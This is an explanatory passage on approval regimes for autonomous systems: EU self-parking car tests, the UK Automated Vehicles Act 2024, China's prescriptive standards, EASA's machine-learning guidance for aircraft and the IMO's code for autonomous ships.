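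EU approval rules for driverless vehicles limit each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepared for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Such a car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in its way. One required test places an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend or at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand further scenarios.

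These tests are easy to compare between manufacturers, but they still depend on a judgement about what to test. The test object must be the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the manufacturer chooses a dummy one metre tall, the car can pass without anyone learning whether it would stop for a crawling baby, so the authority has to notice the omission and object.

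In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the government responsible for authorising vehicles. Its safety principles must aim both to meet the careful and competent driver standard and to improve road safety overall. The Act also makes a named company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government still has to turn the driver standard into something an assessor can apply.

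China is moving towards more prescriptive rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory standard will build on the UN text and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, the standard also introduces standardised test scenarios. Fixed scenarios demand less of the assessor than a safety case does. But developers also know in advance what the car will face, so a pass is weaker evidence of how it will handle other situations.

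### Aircraft and ships

Aviation is introducing machine learning more cautiously, beginning with systems that have a person in charge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs before they enter service, whereas robotaxis were carrying passengers without a driver before most countries had any approval rules for them. The second issue of EASA's guidance, published in 2024, covers software that assists people or works with them. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes networks that keep learning in service. Developers have to define the conditions that a network must handle, show that the data represent them, and estimate how much worse it will perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA adds these steps to the usual V model as a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W. In November 2025 it began consulting on more formal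 specifications.

Ships usually need the approval of the country whose flag they fly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. Like a safety case, the code is goal-based, so it sets out what the ship must achieve and leaves the owner to show how. The owner describes the planned operation and its limits, much like an ODD, and a human master remains responsible even if ashore. The IMO plans to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, gather experience, and then bring a mandatory code into force in January 2032. A flag state can examine an autonomous ship and its route individually, which would be impractical for each of several thousand robotaxis. But so few of these ships are in service that regulators have much less operating experience to check the arguments against.
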